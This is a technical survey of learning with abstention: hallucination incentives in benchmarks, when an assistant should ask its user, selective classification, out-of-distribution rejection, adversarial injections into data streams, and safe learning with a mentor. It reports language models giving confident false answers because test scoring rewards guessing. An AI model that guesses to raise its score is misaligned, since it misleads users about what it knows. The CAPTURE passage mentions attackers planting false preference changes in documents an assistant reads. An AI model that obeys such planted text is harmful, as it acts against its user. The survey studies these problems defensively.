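Most tests of language models correspond to the first row of the table. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a main reason language models keep producing confident falsehoods even after training meant to reduce them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't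 know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its rubric suggests that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with some made-up content.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions. The first abstains on the other 400, while the second guesses and gets 40 of them right. Under the usual marking, the second model scores higher, with 640 points to the first's 600. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the first model still scores 600, but the second scores 640 − 3 × 360 = −440.

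Kalai and colleagues attribute many of these falsehoods to uncertainty that a query could resolve. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only from a text that mentions it. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. They base this on an estimate by Turing, which uses the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to approximate the chance that the next item will be new.

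The exact bound subtracts three corrections from that share. With 100 million training examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, the first two reduce 20% to about 18%. The third measures the model's miscalibration, the mismatch between its probabilities and actual frequencies. A model can therefore avoid the bound by giving up calibration, for instance by answering "I don't know" to everything outside a fixed list of questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, contrasts one-off facts with recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not force errors in this way.

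Their remedy is to state the threshold *t* and the penalty in the instructions of existing tests. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Some national exams already mark this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. The choice of *t* remains somewhat arbitrary, since the real harm of an error depends on the application. But once the instructions state *t*, a single model can do best at every threshold by answering when its confidence is above *t* and abstaining otherwise.

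### When a query is worth its price

A learner with a supervisor can answer, abstain or ask the supervisor. In *CAPTURE*, Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) work out when an assistant that remembers its user's preferences should ask. When the assistant reads that the user now wants something different, the statement may come from the user or from an attacker who planted it in a document. The assistant can accept the change, reject it or ask the user.

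Let *e* be the chance of error if the assistant decides without asking, *r* the chance that the user's reply is wrong, and *k* the loss from asking a question, where an error counts as a loss of 1. Deciding without asking has an expected loss of *e*, and asking and then following the reply has an expected loss of *k* + *r*, so the assistant should ask exactly when *e* is greater than *k* + *r*. For example, if *k* is 1/20 and 10% of replies are wrong, the assistant should ask when its own chance of error is above 15%.

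Suppose *e* is 2% for half of all decisions and 40% for the other half. An assistant that never asks has an average loss of 0.21 per decision, and one that always asks has a loss of 0.15. If it asks only in the uncertain half, the loss falls to 0.085. If the learner can also abstain, it chooses the option with the smallest expected loss: *e* for answering, *c* for abstaining and *k* + *r* for asking.

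The comparison also explains why asking doesn't help with coin flips. A supervisor who sees the same component at the same temperature can't predict its failure either, so *r* is close to 50%. Since *e* is never above 50%, asking isn't worth even a small penalty.

The theorem assumes that genuine and planted statements are equally common, that replies are equally unreliable for both, and that errors in the replies are unrelated to the earlier evidence. Hossain and colleagues caution that the theorem is not evidence of how accurate real replies are. In their setting, replies are accurate almost by definition, because the user's confirmation is part of what makes a change genuine. The rule also counts only how much a reply helps with the current decision. In the cut-off problem, a label narrows the region of disagreement as well, so a query can be worth more than this calculation suggests.

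### An active learner that abstains only on hard inputs

Labels that are nearly coin flips are the main obstacle to active learning with noise. In general, a learner that must answer every input may need on the order of 1/ε² labels to come within ε of the best possible error rate, even if it chooses which labels to request. In *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, Zhu and Nowak (2022) avoid this by letting the learner abstain and counting each abstention as 0.5 − *w* of an error, slightly less than the expected error of a random guess. With *w* = 0.1, an abstention counts as 0.4 of an error, so by Chow's rule abstaining is better than answering when the true probability of "yes" is between 40% and 60%.

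Their hypothesis class consists of functions that give the probability of a "yes" for every input, and they assume that the true function is among them. The learner works in epochs, each about twice as long as the one before, and repeats these steps:

1. Find the function with the lowest total squared error on the labels so far.
2. Keep every function whose total is within a set margin of the lowest. With high probability, the true function is one of them.
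3. For each new input, compute the lowest and the highest probability that any of these functions gives. These are confidence bounds on the true probability.
4. Use the bounds to decide whether to request the label.

With *w* = 0.1, the last step works as follows:

| Bounds on the probability of "yes" | Response during learning |
|---|---|
| 62% to 80% | Answer "yes", no query |
| 45% to 56% | Abstain, no query |
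| 42% to 70% | Query |

In the first row, every remaining function makes "yes" the more likely label, so a query could not change the answer. In the second row, the true probability is in the band where abstaining is best, so a more exact value would not help. The learner queries only if its bounds include 50% and also extend outside the band.

When learning ends, some inputs may still fall in the third row. The finished classifier answers these with the label its best-fitting function predicts. It therefore abstains only where it has established that the label is close to a coin flip, which Zhu and Nowak call proper abstention. The earlier kind of reliable learner abstains because it lacks labels, and its answers are certain. This classifier's answers may be wrong, but an abstention is good evidence that the input is truly hard, so the classifier does not send easy cases to a human expert.

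The number of labels stays small because the bounds only have to shrink to a width of about *w*, however small ε is. For linear functions of *d* attributes, the number of labels is at most proportional to *d*²/*w*² times roughly the cube of the logarithm of 1/ε, which makes its dependence on ε polylogarithmic. The table compares this number with the number needed by a learner that must always answer. The first row uses *d* = 10 and *w* = 0.1 and ignores constants, and the other rows ignore logarithmic factors.

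| Setting | Growth of the label count | Increase when ε falls from 1% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| May abstain, any noise | polylogarithmic in 1/ε | ×1.7 |
| Must answer, no label near a coin flip | constant | ×1 |
| Must answer, few labels near a coin flip | 1/ε | ×10 |
| Must answer, any noise | 1/ε² | ×100 |

The second row is Massart noise, and the third is a case of Tsybakov noise in which the share of inputs within τ of 50% is at most proportional to τ. If Zhu and Nowak's learner replaces each abstention with a coin toss, it achieves both rates, which are the best possible. The coin tosses increase its error by at most *w* times the share of inputs in the band. With *w* = 0.1 and 5% of inputs in the band, that is at most half a percentage point. To get below this, the learner has to reduce *w*, and halving *w* takes about four times as many labels.

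The learner needs fewer labels partly because Zhu and Nowak compare its total loss with the error of the best classifier that must always answer. If they compared it with the best classifier that could also abstain, the learner would have to find out whether a probability of about 40% is just inside or just outside the band, and the number of labels would again grow as 1/ε².

Abstention also keeps the learner from using its label budget on inputs whose two labels are equally likely. Many active learners query every input whose more likely label is still in doubt, and for these inputs no number of queries can resolve the doubt. Zhu and Nowak prove that for any sufficiently large budget of *B* labels, there is a problem on which every such learner has an expected excess error of at least on the order of 1/*B*, while their own learner reaches its target with the same budget.

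Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy showed in 2021 that abstention can give this kind of saving, but their method must maintain a version space, which is usually impractical. The new learner needs only repeated least-squares fits. For finite classes, a variant uses a number of labels that depends on the eluder dimension but not on ε, even if an adversary picks the inputs. For linear functions, the eluder dimension is about *d*·log(1/*w*). Another variant works even when the class does not contain the true function, as long as some function in the class is within ε of the true probability on every input. Zhu's dissertation, *Interactive Machine Learning*, restates these results and extends the exponential saving to neural networks.

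### A labeller who may also abstain

A learner can need far fewer labels if an unsure supervisor abstains instead of guessing. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) compares the two in a problem where the learner must locate a cut-off and can query any input. One labeller always answers, but at a distance Δ from the cut-off is wrong with probability up to (1 − Δ^γ)/2. The other is never wrong but abstains with probability up to 1 − Δ^γ. To locate the cut-off to within ε, the learner needs about ε^(−2γ) queries with the first labeller and about ε^(−γ) with the second, ignoring logarithmic factors.

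When γ = 1 and the distance is 0.01, the labeller who guesses is right 50.5% of the time, so the learner needs about 27,000 answers for the majority to be right with 95% probability. The labeller who abstains answers only one question in a hundred, but one answer is enough, so the learner needs 100 questions on average. Both figures assume that the labeller responds independently each time a question is repeated, which a human expert may not do.

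Yan and colleagues' algorithm can also learn from abstentions. It queries the midpoint and the two quarter points of the interval that still contains the cut-off. If the labeller replies clearly more often at one quarter point than at the midpoint, the cut-off must be closer to the midpoint, and the algorithm discards the outer quarter on that side. This works even if the labels are almost pure noise, and the algorithm does not need to know the labeller's error or abstention rates. However, the abstention rate has to keep rising towards the cut-off. If the labeller abstains on 68% of questions everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, the algorithm can learn nothing from the abstentions in that range and has to rely on the noisy labels.

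### Reliable agnostic learning

Zhu and Nowak's guarantee requires a class that contains, or nearly contains, the true probabilities. Reliable agnostic learning instead allows any relation between inputs and labels. *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (Kanade and Thaler, 2014) describes three versions. In positive reliable learning, the learner may give a false "yes" on at most a share ε of inputs. Its share of false "no" answers may be at most ε higher than that of the best hypothesis in the class that never gives a false "yes". Negative reliable learning swaps the two errors.

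A fully reliable learner can abstain. Its benchmark is a pair of hypotheses from the class that answers where both agree, abstains elsewhere and makes no errors. The learner's error rate must be at most ε, and its abstention rate must be at most ε above the lowest rate achieved by any such pair.

This standard gives a better result in the earlier example of a component that fails only between 0.6 and 0.9. If temperatures are evenly spread, the best single cut-off wrongly gives "yes" on the 10% of inputs above 0.9. The best error-free pair of cut-offs, 0.6 and 1, gives "no" below 0.6 and abstains on the other 40%. A fully reliable learner may err on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

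The weaker reference may also make the learner's task computationally easier. A majority rule gives "yes" when most of the attributes on a hidden list are present. For these rules, Kanade and Thaler found a fully reliable algorithm whose running time grows roughly like 2 to the power √*n* for *n* attributes. No algorithm known at the time could match the best majority rule on arbitrary data nearly as quickly.

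### Setting a risk limit for a trained network

The user of a modern neural network can set a risk limit, such as an error rate of at most 2% on the inputs it answers, even though the network has no list of surviving hypotheses and nobody can check whether its class contains the true rule. This takes a confidence score for ranking the inputs and a threshold below which the network abstains. Raising the threshold lowers both coverage and selective risk. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold.

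The usual confidence score is the largest of the network's final outputs, which are positive, add up to 1 and look like probabilities. For the threshold, it does not matter whether they really are probabilities, as long as inputs with higher scores are more often right. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, set the threshold with labelled examples that the network did not train on:

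1. Sort these held-out examples by confidence and choose a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the accepted examples and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true selective risk. This is the error rate at which so few errors would occur only with a small probability, δ divided by the number of thresholds the search will try.
4. If the bound is below the limit, lower the threshold to accept more inputs. Otherwise, raise it. Then repeat from step 2.

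With 25,000 held-out examples, the search takes 15 rounds. For a limit of 2% and δ = 0.1%, the bound in step 3 requires at least 476 labeled accepted examples, even if the network gets all of them right.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on standard image collections, including ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories. Under ImageNet's "top-5" measure, an answer counts as right if the true category is among the network's five best guesses. The table shows coverage on separate test images.

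| Task and network | Coverage at a 2% limit | Coverage at a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet top-5, ResNet-50 | 59% | 88% |
| ImageNet top-5, VGG-16 | 54% | 83% |
| ImageNet single guess, ResNet-50 | 26% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories), VGG-16 | 85% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), VGG-16 | 21% | 45% |

They presented the first result as a 2% error guaranteed with 99.9% probability, and the measured error on the test images was 1.9%. However, the guarantee appears slightly too strong. The network made errors on 1.81% of about 14,850 accepted held-out images, for which their formula gives a bound of about 2.3% at that confidence level. The networks are long outdated, but the method does not depend on them.

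A user can also fix the coverage and accept whatever risk results. For 90% coverage, the user sets the threshold at the score that 10% of the held-out examples fall below, as *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes. Fixing the coverage suits a hospital whose experts have time for one case in ten. A hospital that cannot accept more than a certain number of errors would need a risk limit instead. Conformal methods use held-out data in a similar way to determine when a robot should ask for help.

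### When confidence scores fail

A poor confidence score reduces coverage, but the bound on selective risk still holds. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried a score based on how much the output varies when parts of the network are switched off at random. On the small CIFAR images, it did as well as using the network's largest output as the score. On ImageNet, with a single guess and 60% coverage, the error rate was more than 20% with this score and 10% with the largest output.

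The bound covers only the average over all accepted inputs. Suppose 5% of accepted inputs come from an unusual group of patients, and the network is wrong on 30% of that group and 0.5% of everyone else. The overall error rate is just under 2%, so the network meets its limit even though its answers for that group are of little use. The guarantee also stops holding once the inputs no longer resemble the held-out examples.

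Training can damage confidence scores too. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI comparison in which the language model GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training, but much less so after reinforcement learning. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, attribute such damage to rewards that depend only on whether an answer is right, since these do not penalise guesses. Their method has the model also output a confidence *q*, and adds to the reward a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between *q* and the outcome. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If a model is right 30% of the time, its expected reward is 0.09 when *q* is 30%, but −0.27 when *q* is 90%. In general, the expected reward is highest when *q* equals the true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues report that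 this training improves both accuracy and calibration. A user can apply Chow's rule directly to the resulting confidence.

Permitting a language model to abstain works for some models but not for others. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented names of microbes. Each model had to state how much is known about each species and could reply "NA" if it did not recognise the name. Of the responses, 66% were "NA" and 33.6% classified a species that does not exist. The rate of these errors ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a small Llama model. It was 2.5% for the full-sized GPT-5, so a larger model is not necessarily better at this. A model that always replied "NA" would get a perfect score, so the test cannot detect models that abstain too often.

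High accuracy does not imply good abstention either. According to the website Live in the Future, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, correctly answered 57% of the questions on its AA-Omniscience knowledge test, a record at the time, but had a hallucination rate of 86%. If that rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, GPT-5.5 answered about 94% of the questions and was wrong on about 39% of those. With 1 point for each correct answer and 3 points off for each wrong one, it would have scored about −54 per 100 questions, while a model that always abstained would have scored 0. A model that knew about the penalty might have abstained more often.

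## Inputs unlike those the learner was trained on

The bound on a trained network's selective risk holds only while new inputs come from the same source as the held-out examples. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19. They also describe spammers who keep varying explicit images to get past a filter. Once a spammer finds one image that the filter wrongly accepts, he can send it thousands of times, and the error rate may approach 100% whatever risk limit the user has set.

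The perfectly reliable learner described earlier avoids such errors in a realizable problem, but for many classes it abstains on nearly everything. Goldwasser and colleagues instead allow a small share of errors, which gives useful coverage for every class with a finite VC dimension. However, their learner needs a batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides where to abstain.

### Searching for a rule that disagrees

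The learner receives *n* labelled inputs from a training distribution P and *n* unlabelled test inputs. The test inputs may come from any other distribution Q, or from an adversary who knows the learner's classifier. The algorithm, called Rejectron, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier *h* that fits all the training labels.
2. Among the rules in the class that also fit all the training labels, find the one that disagrees with *h* on the most test inputs, leaving out those on which the learner already abstains.
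3. If this rule disagrees with *h* on more than a share ε of the test inputs, abstain wherever the two differ and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Suppose a component fails only within one unknown range of temperatures. All 1,000 training examples have the label "no", so *h* always answers "no". Of the 1,000 test inputs, 200 lie between 0.60 and 0.61, where there are no training inputs. A rule that predicts failure only in that gap fits every training label and disagrees with *h* on 20% of the test inputs, so Rejectron abstains there. If no other gap between training inputs contains more than five test inputs, no remaining rule disagrees with *h* on more than 0.5% of the test inputs. This is below ε = 1%, so the algorithm stops.

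A perfectly reliable learner would abstain on every new temperature between the training inputs, because any such temperature could lie within a tiny failure range. A learner that abstained only far from its training data might answer all 200 inputs in the gap, because the gap is narrow. A learner can see that so many test inputs depend on the same undecided question only by looking at the whole batch.

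Rejectron has two guarantees. First, it gives wrong answers on at most a share ε of the test inputs. The true rule fits all the training labels, so it is a candidate in step 2, and the algorithm would not stop if *h* were wrong on more than that share. Second, it seldom abstains on fresh inputs from P. It never abstains on a training input, since all the candidates agree with *h* there. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. With so few rounds, the region where it abstains stays simple, and a simple region that contains no training inputs is unlikely to contain many fresh inputs from P.

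No method can guarantee a low abstention rate on test inputs, because these may be entirely unlike the training inputs. But the abstention rate on the test distribution Q exceeds the rate on the training distribution P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If 10% of test inputs come from a new source and the rest from P, the abstention rate is at most 10 percentage points higher than on P.

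### How much data the two guarantees take

For a class of VC dimension *d*, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a bound on both the error rate and the rate of abstaining on ordinary inputs. With *n* labelled and *n* unlabelled inputs, each rate is at most √((2*d*/*n*)·log₂(2*n*)) + log₂(1/δ)/*n* with probability at least 1 − δ, even if an adversary replaces any number of the test inputs. For a single failure range, *d* is 2. With δ = 5%, the bound is then 7.6% for 10,000 inputs of each kind and 0.9% for a million of each. The learner can also lower one rate by letting the other rise. With a million of each, it can limit errors to 0.1% by abstaining on up to 8.4% of ordinary inputs.

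When training and test inputs come from the same source, an ordinary learner's error rate falls roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that when the source can change, √(*d*/*n*) is the best possible rate for some classes, so halving both rates takes about four times as much data. More labels cannot make up for too few unlabelled test inputs, or vice versa. If noise means that even the best rule may be wrong on 1% of training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that both rates stay below about 3.5%.

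They tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. It trains a second classifier to tell test images from training images, and abstains on those that clearly belong to the test set. The training set had 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. Each of the two test sets was half ordinary letters and half unusual images. The unusual images were capitals in the first set and, in the second, 3,000 near-copies of one misclassified image per letter, each with a single pixel slightly changed. With a suitable threshold, the simplified version made few errors on either set and seldom abstained on ordinary letters.

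SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain without seeing any test inputs, had an error rate of 0.8% on the set with capitals and 77% on the set with near-copies. (The second figure is too high for a set in which half the images were ordinary letters, so it presumably covers only the near-copies.)

All these results assume that the same rule labels the training and test inputs. A change in the law on what counts as an illegal image would break this assumption. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that no number of unlabelled test inputs can reveal such a change. Abstention can also be harmful if the learner abstains mainly on one group of people. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using their method where the training data underrepresent a group, as with face classifiers trained mostly on light-skinned people.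 They recommend collecting better data instead.

### A fixed price for each abstention

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, assign a fixed penalty *c* to each abstention, as in Chow's rule. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution".) Several rules may fit the training labels, and the learner's average penalty on the test inputs depends on which of them is correct. Their learner chooses where to abstain to minimize the highest of these possible averages.

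In the example with the gap, answering everywhere risks an average penalty of 0.2, because the component may fail throughout the gap. With *c* = 0.1, abstaining on the 200 inputs in the gap brings a guaranteed penalty of 0.02, and failures in some other gap could add at most 0.005, so the worst case is 0.025. This calculation uses only the training data and the test inputs, so the learner does almost as well as it would if P and Q were known.

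The expected penalty is at most *c* times the total variation distance plus 2*d*·log₂(3*n*)/*n*. For a single failure range, with *n* = 10,000, *c* = 0.1 and 10% of test inputs from a new source, the bound is 0.01 + 0.006 = 0.016. The second term falls almost as fast as an ordinary learner's error rate as *n* grows. Kalai and Kanade avoid the square root because they minimise the penalty on the test inputs directly, without separately limiting abstentions on inputs from P. Their bound holds only on average, and making it hold with high probability adds a term on the order of *c*/√*n*.

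### Computing time

Both methods must repeatedly find the rule with the fewest errors on an artificial data set. Rejectron's set contains *n* + 1 copies of each training example and one copy of each remaining test input, with the test inputs labelled the opposite of *h*'s answer. Finding such a rule for arbitrary labels is NP-hard even for some very simple classes.

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) reduces this requirement. Its algorithm splits the inputs by whether *h* answers "yes" or "no". Within each part, it trains classifiers that recognise test inputs while almost never flagging a training input. This requires only a reliable agnostic learner, as described earlier. Conversely, any efficient method with Goldwasser and colleagues' two guarantees yields an efficient reliable agnostic learner. For conjunctions, an efficient algorithm of either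 kind would also give an efficient way to learn rules that join several conjunctions with "or", a problem that has been open for decades.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that rejecting a whole test set is computationally no easier than deciding which individual inputs to reject. When a learner rejects a test set, it has told the test inputs apart from the training inputs. Their method turns this into a weak test for single inputs, then repeatedly splits the inputs into regions until each region is either safe to answer or contains almost only training inputs or almost only test inputs. It follows that efficient algorithms of either kind are unlikely to exist for linear classifiers with arbitrary training distributions.

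Assuming more about the training inputs can avoid this problem. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives efficient algorithms for linear classifiers when these inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. If the classifier's boundary also passes through the centre of that distribution, the learner does not need unlabelled test inputs.

Another approach, from Klivans and colleagues, lets the learner query the labels of inputs of its choice before it sees the test set. The learner uses these labels to locate the boundary closely and answers only on inputs at a safe distance from it. It then transforms the remaining training inputs so that many of them lie far from the boundary, and repeats. This method is efficient for any training and test distributions.

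### Inserted inputs in a random stream

A learner often has to respond to each input before it sees the next, as in the model of Goel and colleagues, where an adversary inserts inputs into a random stream. The learner sees the correct label after each of the *T* rounds but never finds out whether the input was inserted. Wrong answers count against it on every input, but abstentions count only on inputs from the original random stream. Under the KWIK standard, by contrast, every input may be adversarial and every abstention counts.

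For cut-offs, the perfectly reliable learner makes no mistakes in a million rounds and averages at most about 28 wrongful abstentions, however many inputs the adversary inserts. Inserted inputs have correct labels, so they can only shrink the learner's region of disagreement.

Other classes require the learner to risk a few mistakes. Suppose a component fails in two separate temperature ranges, and ordinary inputs rarely fall in the second. A perfectly reliable learner would abstain almost everywhere, because the new input might lie in that range. Goel and colleagues' learner looks at the nearest labelled input on each side. If both have the same label, it gives that label, and otherwise it abstains. It makes at most two mistakes, because each one reveals either a new failure range or the space between the two. The number of wrongful abstentions grows only with the logarithm of *T*.

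### A known distribution

If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, a similar result holds for every class with a finite VC dimension *d*. Over *T* rounds, Goel and colleagues' learner makes at most *d*²·ln *T* mistakes and 6*d* wrongful abstentions on average. They conjectured that *d* could replace *d*², and Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues proved it in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026). For *d* = 10 and a million rounds, the bound on mistakes falls from about 1,400 to 480, and the bound on wrongful abstentions falls from 60 to 2.

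The new learner calculates a score for how much its version space leaves undecided. The score is the sum, over *k* from 0 to *d*, of *T*^*k* times the probability that the version space shatters *k* fresh ordinary inputs. When an input arrives, the learner calculates the score that each label would leave. If both labels would leave more than three quarters of the current score, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave the higher score, so a mistake removes at least a quarter of the current score.

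For cut-offs, the score is 1 + *T*ρ, where ρ is the probability that an ordinary input falls in the region of disagreement. If *T* is 1,000, ordinary inputs are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the region runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the score is 401. For an input of 0.4, a "no" would reduce the score to 301 and a "yes" would reduce it to 101, so the learner answers "no". The score starts at 1,001 and never falls below 1, so the learner makes at most 24 mistakes.

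The learner abstains only once ρ is below 1/1,000. Ordinary inputs rarely land in such a small region, so if many inputs do, the adversary must have inserted most of them, and the learner is not penalized for abstaining on those. The learner updates its version space only after a mistake, so it does not need the label when it abstains, and neither does Goel and colleagues' learner.

### An unknown distribution

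A learner that does not know the distribution can't simply estimate ρ from the stream, because the adversary controls part of it. For example, the adversary can make the share of undecided inputs look close to zero by repeating an input whose label is already known. For rectangles and for classes of VC dimension 1, Goel and colleagues found learners whose mistakes and wrongful abstentions both grow roughly like √*T*.

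For some classes of VC dimension 1, this growth is unavoidable. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* proves this using a tree in which each hypothesis is a path downward, and only the nodes on the true path are labeled "yes". With a million rounds, each node has about 1,000 children, and the stream consists of about 1,000 blocks. The inputs in each block are random children of one node on the true path, and exactly one of those children is labeled "yes". One block, chosen at random, contains the ordinary inputs, and the adversary inserts the rest.

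Until the learner sees the "yes" in a block, answering "no" is wrong about once in 1,000 rounds. Abstaining is wrongful about as often, because the learner can't tell which block is ordinary. So over a million rounds, mistakes and wrongful abstentions total on the order of 1,000. A learner that knew the distribution would recognise the ordinary block and abstain in all the others.

For every class with finite VC dimension *d*, the learner in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* keeps both mistakes and wrongful abstentions to roughly *T*^(3/4) over *T* rounds. In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(*dT*) and proved a matching lower bound. For *d* = 1 and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls from about 32,000 errors to 1,000. They also settled the tradeoff between the two kinds of error. A learner that makes on the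 order of *T*^α mistakes must accept on the order of *d*·*T*^(1−α) wrongful abstentions. In the same example, limiting mistakes to about 32 would mean accepting about 32,000 wrongful abstentions.

These rates hold, up to constants, even if the learner never sees the labels of inputs on which it abstains. But they require the adversary to choose its insertions in advance. If it can react to earlier ordinary inputs and to the learner's answers, guarantees are known only for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. For linear classifiers with *p* attributes, Blanchard and colleagues' bound includes a term proportional to *p*⁵·(ln *T*)⁵. With two attributes and a million rounds, that term is about 16 million before constants, which exceeds the number of rounds, so the bound is informative only for much longer streams. It is not known whether every class with a finite VC dimension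 is learnable against such an adversary.

Noise has received less attention in this setting. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* corrects parts of Goel and colleagues' argument for unknown distributions. It also gives a learner for cut-offs that tolerates randomly flipped labels if the distribution is known.

### What each method needs

| Method | Labels | Unlabelled test inputs | Knowledge of the distribution | Computing time |
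|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejectron (Goldwasser and colleagues) | *n* training labels | *n*, in advance | None | Repeated searches for the best rule, often intractable |
| Fixed price per abstention (Kalai and Kanade) | *n* training labels | *n*, in advance | None | As for Rejectron, but polynomial for linear regression |
| Linear classifiers with queries (Klivans and colleagues) | Training labels and chosen labels | None | None | Polynomial |
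| Stream, known distribution (Blanchard and colleagues) | After each mistake | None | Exact | Typically exponential in *d* |
| Stream, unknown distribution (Blanchard and colleagues) | After each round, or only after each answer | None | None | Typically exponential in *d* |

The stream methods count labels differently from active learning, because the learner is assumed to receive them without asking. In Goel and colleagues' example, the doctor would have to learn the correct diagnosis of every patient she treats and, in the basic version, of every patient she refers elsewhere. If a supervisor has to provide each label, a million rounds may require up to a million queries, even if the learner makes few mistakes.

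*Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies abstention to agents that learn by imitating an expert and then act in an environment whose dynamics have changed. These agents abstain by handing control to the expert.

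## Irreversible mistakes and a mentor who can be asked

An agent that makes an irreversible mistake may never be able to use what it learned. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it doesn't know which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, an agent that picks at random expects to earn about *T*/2 less over *T* steps than someone who knows the right action. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to *T*. No learning algorithm can do better, because the agent can only find out which action is right by trying one, and then it can't switch.

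Theorists can avoid this problem by assuming resets or recoverable errors, or by comparing the agent only with what it can still achieve from its present state, as the guarantee for R-max does. Under that comparison, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, since all its actions there are equally bad. Other work gives the agent enough prior knowledge to stay safe. Plaut and colleagues instead give it a mentor, and in "Heaven or Hell" the agent needs to ask the mentor only once.

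### The chance of surviving every round

In their model, the agent receives an input in each round and either chooses an action or queries the mentor. Each action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. An agent with a payoff of 99.9% in every round has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds and a less than 0.01% chance of avoiding it for 10,000.

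Sublinear regret, the usual goal in online learning, is too weak here. A risk of 1/√*T* per round goes to zero as *T* grows, but over a million rounds the risks add up to 1,000, and catastrophe is practically certain. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to go to zero, which they call subconstant regret. They define regret as the logarithm of the mentor's chance of survival minus the logarithm of the agent's. If the mentor has a 99% chance of surviving and the agent 98%, the regret is about 0.01. The logarithms matter when the mentor is unlikely to survive. If the mentor has a 1% chance and the agent 0.01%, the plain difference is under one percentage point, but the regret is 4.6.

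The total can shrink as the number of rounds grows because the agent knows *T* in advance and is more careful from the first round when *T* is larger.

The agent never observes its payoffs. When a surgical robot completes an operation without incident, the outcome doesn't reveal whether the risk of catastrophe was zero or 2%. All the agent's information comes from queries. When it asks, the mentor shows the action that their fixed policy gives for the current input, and the agent takes it. The mentor's policy does not have to be optimal. The agent must also become self-sufficient, so the number of queries has to grow more slowly than *T*.

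### Why a mentor is not enough

Without further assumptions, no agent can meet both requirements. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than *T*, then in the worst case the agent's chance of causing a catastrophe tends to 100%, even if the mentor never causes one. This holds even when the risks never change and the inputs are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

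The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into *f* equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is safe there. The safe action has no risk, while the other action's risk is zero at both ends of the section and rises with slope *L* to a peak of *L*/(2*f*) in the middle. Because both actions are harmless where two sections meet, the safe action can change from one section to the next without a jump in risk. The sections are therefore independent, and a query in one gives no information about the others.

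Suppose there are a million rounds and 100,000 sections, *L* is 1, and the agent makes at most 10,000 queries. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The queries reach at most 10% of the sections.
2. In the other sections, the agent can only guess, so it is wrong half the time. That makes about 450,000 wrong choices.
3. The average risk of a wrong choice is half the peak of 1/200,000, or 1/400,000.
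4. These risks add up to 1.125, so the agent avoids catastrophe with a probability of about e^(−1.125), or 32%.

With 10¹² rounds, 10⁸ queries and 10¹⁰ sections, the agent queries a far smaller share of inputs, and its chance of survival falls to about one in 240,000. The mentor, who knows the safe action in every section, is certain to survive in both cases.

The number of sections has to lie between the number of queries and the number of rounds. With only 10,000 sections, the agent could query each one once. With a million, a wrong choice would do so little harm that an agent that was wrong in every round would still survive about 78% of the time. Plaut and colleagues use the square root of the product of the number of queries and the number of rounds, which gives the 100,000 sections in the example. The sum of the risks is roughly proportional to *T*/*f*, which grows without limit because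 *f* grows more slowly than *T*.

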